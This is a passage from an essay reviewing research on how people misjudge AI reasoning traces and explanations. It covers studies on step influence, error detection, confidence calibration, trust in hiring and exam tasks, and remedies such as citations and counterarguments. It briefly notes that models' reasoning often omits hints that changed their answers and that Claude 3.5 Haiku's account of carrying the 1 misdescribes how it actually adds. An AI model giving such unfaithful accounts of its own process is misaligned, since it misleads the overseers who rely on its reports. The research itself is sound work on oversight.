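The Facebook paper mentioned the drift only briefly, and the press supplied most of the drama. A reporter who checked the paper would have found a much calmer account. Checking the autoencoder announcement would have turned up the metaphor itself, because the company had used the word "thoughts" in the title.

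The claim that the two programs "invented a language" wasn't absurd, since repeating a phrase could have been a way to show how many items a program wanted. Editing the repetitions and watching whether the other program's offers changed could have helped to check this, and the same kind of test can help with odd phrases in written reasoning. A less clickable headline, saying that two programs had slipped into bad English because nobody rewarded them for good English, would have covered most of the story.

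## How people misread AI explanations

People can understand every sentence of a model's written reasoning and still be wrong about how the model used it. The text gives them much more information than a headline would, is usually in plain English, and often sounds like a person working through a problem.

### Guessing which steps mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. The reasoning came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on 15 simple maths problems. To find the real influences, the researchers removed one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, the removed one had influenced it. They turned off random word choice in the models so that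 any change came from the removal.

The 80 participants all had a university degree and spoke English as their first language. Each answered 50 questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and participants had to pick the one whose removal would change the target. A hint showed how the changed target would begin.

Participants averaged 29%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better, nor did frequent AI users, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

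One problem was about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options included an earlier sentence that repeats the problem's figures, including the 60 metres, and "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The right answer was the "Hmm" sentence, although the one with the figures looks like the obvious choice. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model started its next sentence differently. It probably didn't need the sentence with the figures because the 60 metres was still in the problem itself.

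A coherent story misleads people here because they read the text as they would read a person's argument. They look for an earlier sentence that justifies the later one, and once they find it, they have no reason to keep looking. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time. Participants averaged 20.9% on Qwen's reasoning, slightly below chance, so they seem to have shared a rule that led them to the wrong sentences. On DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they averaged 37.8%.

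The test measures a sentence's influence on the next sentence, not on the answer. Removing "Hmm, let me break this down" may only change the order in which the model mentions things. Someone could fail this test and still know which multiplication gave the final result. The experiment is good evidence that people can't tell from a trace what caused each sentence, but weaker evidence about whether they can pick out the main calculations.

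### Finding mistakes and gaps

People can also check a trace for errors, which doesn't require knowing how the model used each sentence. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people a picture, a short story, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in the story was morally acceptable. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and planted one kind of error in the rest. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error.

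| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% |
| An important step left out | 39.4% |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% |
| An invented detail added | 66.3% |

Readers were worst at noticing omissions. This matters because models' written reasoning often leaves out a hint that changed the answer, which gives readers no statement to question. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in model reasoning that had not been tampered with.

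When the reasoning used phrases such as "it is evident that", the odds that a reader would report an error were also about 39% lower than with a neutral tone. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system hardly changed. People who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to report an error, but either could be the cause, since finding an error is a good reason to disagree.

The layout of the reasoning may also matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats. The most popular format presented a plan followed by its execution. With that format, readers found the step containing a planted error 57.1% of the time and reported errors in 19.2% of correct traces. With ordinary step-by-step text, the figures were 95.5% and 7.7%. In every format, participants disagreed widely about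 which step was key. Each of these percentages comes from fewer than 50 judgements, so a larger study might rank the formats differently, but the results are a good reason not to choose a format by its popularity.

### Confidence in the wrong answers

A reader who can't check the steps may still get a sense of whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate that sense is. Participants saw a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, are now old, and they wrote the explanations after choosing their answers.

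The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its answer. They scored both with a measure called AUC:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer got more confidence than the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

Suppose someone rates two right answers 90% and 60%, and two wrong answers 70% and 50%. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher rating in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives about 0.5.

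The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and the people between 0.59 and 0.60. So the models had useful information about which of their answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, people's main mistake was overestimating how often the models were right.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

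### What visible reasoning does to trust

Extra trust is harmless when the AI system is right, so researchers need to test what happens when people have a good reason to overrule it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people act as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants made a decision, saw an AI recommendation, and decided again. They earned money for correct decisions.

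For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI system had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a rating for personality fit, which affected the right decision more than either of the others, and the researchers told them that the AI system didn't have this rating. In this second half, participants who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI system's recommendation 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who saw brief reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw long reasoning.

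Agreeing more often reduced the benefit of the extra rating, which raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning but by only 15.0 points among those who saw the long version. The differences are modest and the task was artificial, but the sample was large and the researchers registered their plan in advance. The reasoning was an edited version of what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, much like the summaries users see in commercial products.

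*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject but would usually struggle to solve the problems. There were five groups of 25, and each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong.

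| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the table, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, and they accepted more of the right ones. This doesn't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, a claim Kambhampati and colleagues repeat in their case against treating traces as thoughts. Acceptance of wrong answers was about four points higher among people who saw the one-sided argument, but each group made only about 100 judgements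 of wrong answers, so chance could easily explain the difference.

People were also asked whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the traces, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterwards. The texts that people rated highest for explaining the process had played no part in it, as one would expect from Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful accounts.

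### When explanations helped

The same experiment also provides some of the better evidence that explanations can help. When people said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged correctly 46.7% of the time if they saw only the answer and 58.9% if they also saw the trace. People who already knew the answer did best with no explanation, though there were few such cases.

In the first half of the hiring experiment, participants made slightly better decisions when they saw the AI system's reasoning. In that half, the system had as much information as they did and was better at using it. Lim and colleagues' participants found nearly all the planted errors in ordinary step-by-step text. Explanations seem most useful when they contain something a reader can check, or when people would otherwise trust the system too little.

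*LLM4Trust* (2026), a smaller study, found a larger effect. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without explanations from a language model. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. That is a real benefit if it holds up, but a study like this can't show that people would notice a bad explanation unless it includes some.

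### Feeling that one understands

Psychologists had found similar mistakes long before people read explanations from language models. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand how something works in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated themselves again. The second ratings were lower because writing the explanations had exposed gaps in their understanding. Participants were more overconfident about mechanisms than about facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

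One suggested cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a question about either. Someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a speaker isn't asking about radio waves. Similarly, a person who has learned to get good answers from a chatbot may feel they know how it produces them.

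According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Michael Chromik and colleagues tested for this illusion by giving people explanations of an AI system's decisions. Participants felt they understood the system but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases. It is less certain that conversation with a chatbot strengthens the illusion, but *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that it could, because people may mistake what they can easily look up for what they know.

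### The appeal of irrelevant neuroscience

People also like explanations for reasons that have little to do with their quality. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that they prefer explanations that are longer, give more causes, or add a label that explains nothing.

In a well-known 2008 study, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of findings in psychology. The bad ones only restated the finding. Some explanations of each kind also included an irrelevant remark about the brain. One finding was that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble imagining another person's point of view, and the irrelevant remark was that brain scans connect the effect with circuits in the frontal lobe. Remarks like this made bad explanations more satisfying to the 81 novices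 and 22 neuroscience students, but not to the 48 experts.

In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the study online with 430 people and some changes to the design. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised the ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. But in their classroom version, run over several years, 887 students rated the good explanation highest when it had no neuroscience in it. These students judged only one finding, though, and responses to different findings varied a lot. Väth and colleagues also cite a review of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people, which found a small but reliable effect among laypeople. The evidence is weaker for a related claim, that pictures of brains make an article more convincing. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*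 lists several failed attempts to replicate it.

All these explanations were about human psychology, so they apply to AI only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, because mentioning a feature in layer 20 could make an empty explanation sound scientific in much the same way. Someone could test this with Weisberg's design. For example, "The model answered Paris because it judged that Paris was the right answer" explains nothing. If people rated it higher with "and a feature in layer 20 was active" added, the effect would extend to explanations of AI.

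### What "very likely" means to different people

An explanation may also include a phrase such as "very likely", which people interpret in very different ways. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses it for a probability of 90 to 100%. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarizes research by David Budescu and colleagues, who found that people's interpretations of such terms often didn't match the official scale and that giving them the scale helped only slightly. People tended to read high-probability terms as too low and low-probability terms as too high.

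People can interpret the same probability word very differently. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, some people took "very likely" to mean less than 10%, and others took it to mean 100%. A person may use a word fairly consistently but differently from other people, according to several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. A model could therefore choose its words carefully and still leave two readers with different ideas of the risk.

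Steyvers and colleagues had AI models say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and people's confidence rose in that order, so such phrases can rank a model's answers. But we still rely mainly on an analogy with weather and climate to estimate how much two readers would differ in the probability they infer when a chatbot calls a diagnosis "very likely".

### Experts

Training helps with some of these mistakes but not all. In a 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists often put too much trust in tools meant to explain their models. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) adds that users typically didn't use the tools as the designers intended. The tools of that time mostly displayed numbers and charts showing, for example, how much each fact contributed to a prediction, so the study is better evidence about how professionals behave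 than about today's verbalizers.

More recent work suggests that experts still have reason to be careful. Palod and colleagues mention researchers who read traces and concluded that models reason better because they have picked up human-like habits of thought. They argue, without an experiment to test it, that familiar problem-solving phrases made this conclusion seem more convincing than it should. Levy and colleagues found no advantage for people with scientific training, but they didn't test language model researchers.

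Experts in other fields make these mistakes too. Väth and colleagues were struck that some neuroscientists with years of experience gave high marks to "explanations" that only restated the finding. In the avalanche study, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, so when forecasters warn the public, they may mean something quite different from what the public understands.

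### Remedies that researchers have tried

The simplest remedy is for the model to say how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect from their second experiment by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers didn't improve. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. The warning would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer or ask a specialist. Adding a number after each phrase wouldn't solve everything either, because people often ignore guides that translate such words into numbers, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities*.

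General warnings mostly seem to lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who read about specific risks of asking a language model for health information generally trusted it less, relative to a search engine, than people who saw a standard disclaimer, though the difference wasn't significant for every kind of health question. Explaining the mechanism had no significant effect on trust or on people's confidence in their decisions. Lower trust is an improvement only if people become more doubtful about wrong answers than about right ones.

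Links to evidence let readers check individual claims. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that links the claims in a model's answer to passages in research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this tool than with an ordinary interface, but they didn't rely on the model significantly less, perhaps because they had little time to edit what it wrote. According to Palod and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the wrong ones.

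Another approach is to show where an explanation might fail. Palod and colleagues tested something close to this by giving people arguments for and against an answer. With these arguments, people accepted 7 points more of the right answers and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones than with the answer alone. No other addition clearly improved both figures. The groups were small, so the result is promising but not established. The arguments were also about the answer, so they wouldn't necessarily reveal that an explanation had misdescribed how the model reached it.

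Asking people to predict what the system will do next might reduce their overconfidence, just as writing explanations of how zips and can openers work did. Chromik and colleagues used prediction only to measure understanding, so their result shows that people need help but doesn't show whether practising prediction would help them. To test this, a study could have people make predictions, tell them which were wrong, and then check whether they predict new cases better or are only less confident.

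### What a test of understanding has to measure

Asking people whether an explanation was clear or helpful is a poor test, since they may give the highest ratings to a text that had nothing to do with the answer. Measuring only trust is no better. If a system is always right, people who believe everything will get a perfect score, so a test needs wrong answers as well as right ones. It also needs explanations with important steps missing, because readers find those errors hardest to spot.

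Hiding a defect in a system is a useful way to test explanations, because an explanation that gives people a correct idea of the system should help them notice what it can't do. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) used this method with a system that answers questions about pictures. The researchers interfered with the system's input without telling participants, who saw the pictures in full colour and then rated the system's abilities, such as recognizing colours.

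Even someone who passes all of these tests may have the wrong idea of how the system works. Readers who believe Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 will predict its sums as well as readers who know about the separate routes. Researchers could tell the two groups apart by asking what would happen to the model's answer to 36 + 59 if someone suppressed the features for "ends in 6". Only readers who know about the separate routes would have a particular reason to expect an answer of roughly the right size with the wrong last digit.
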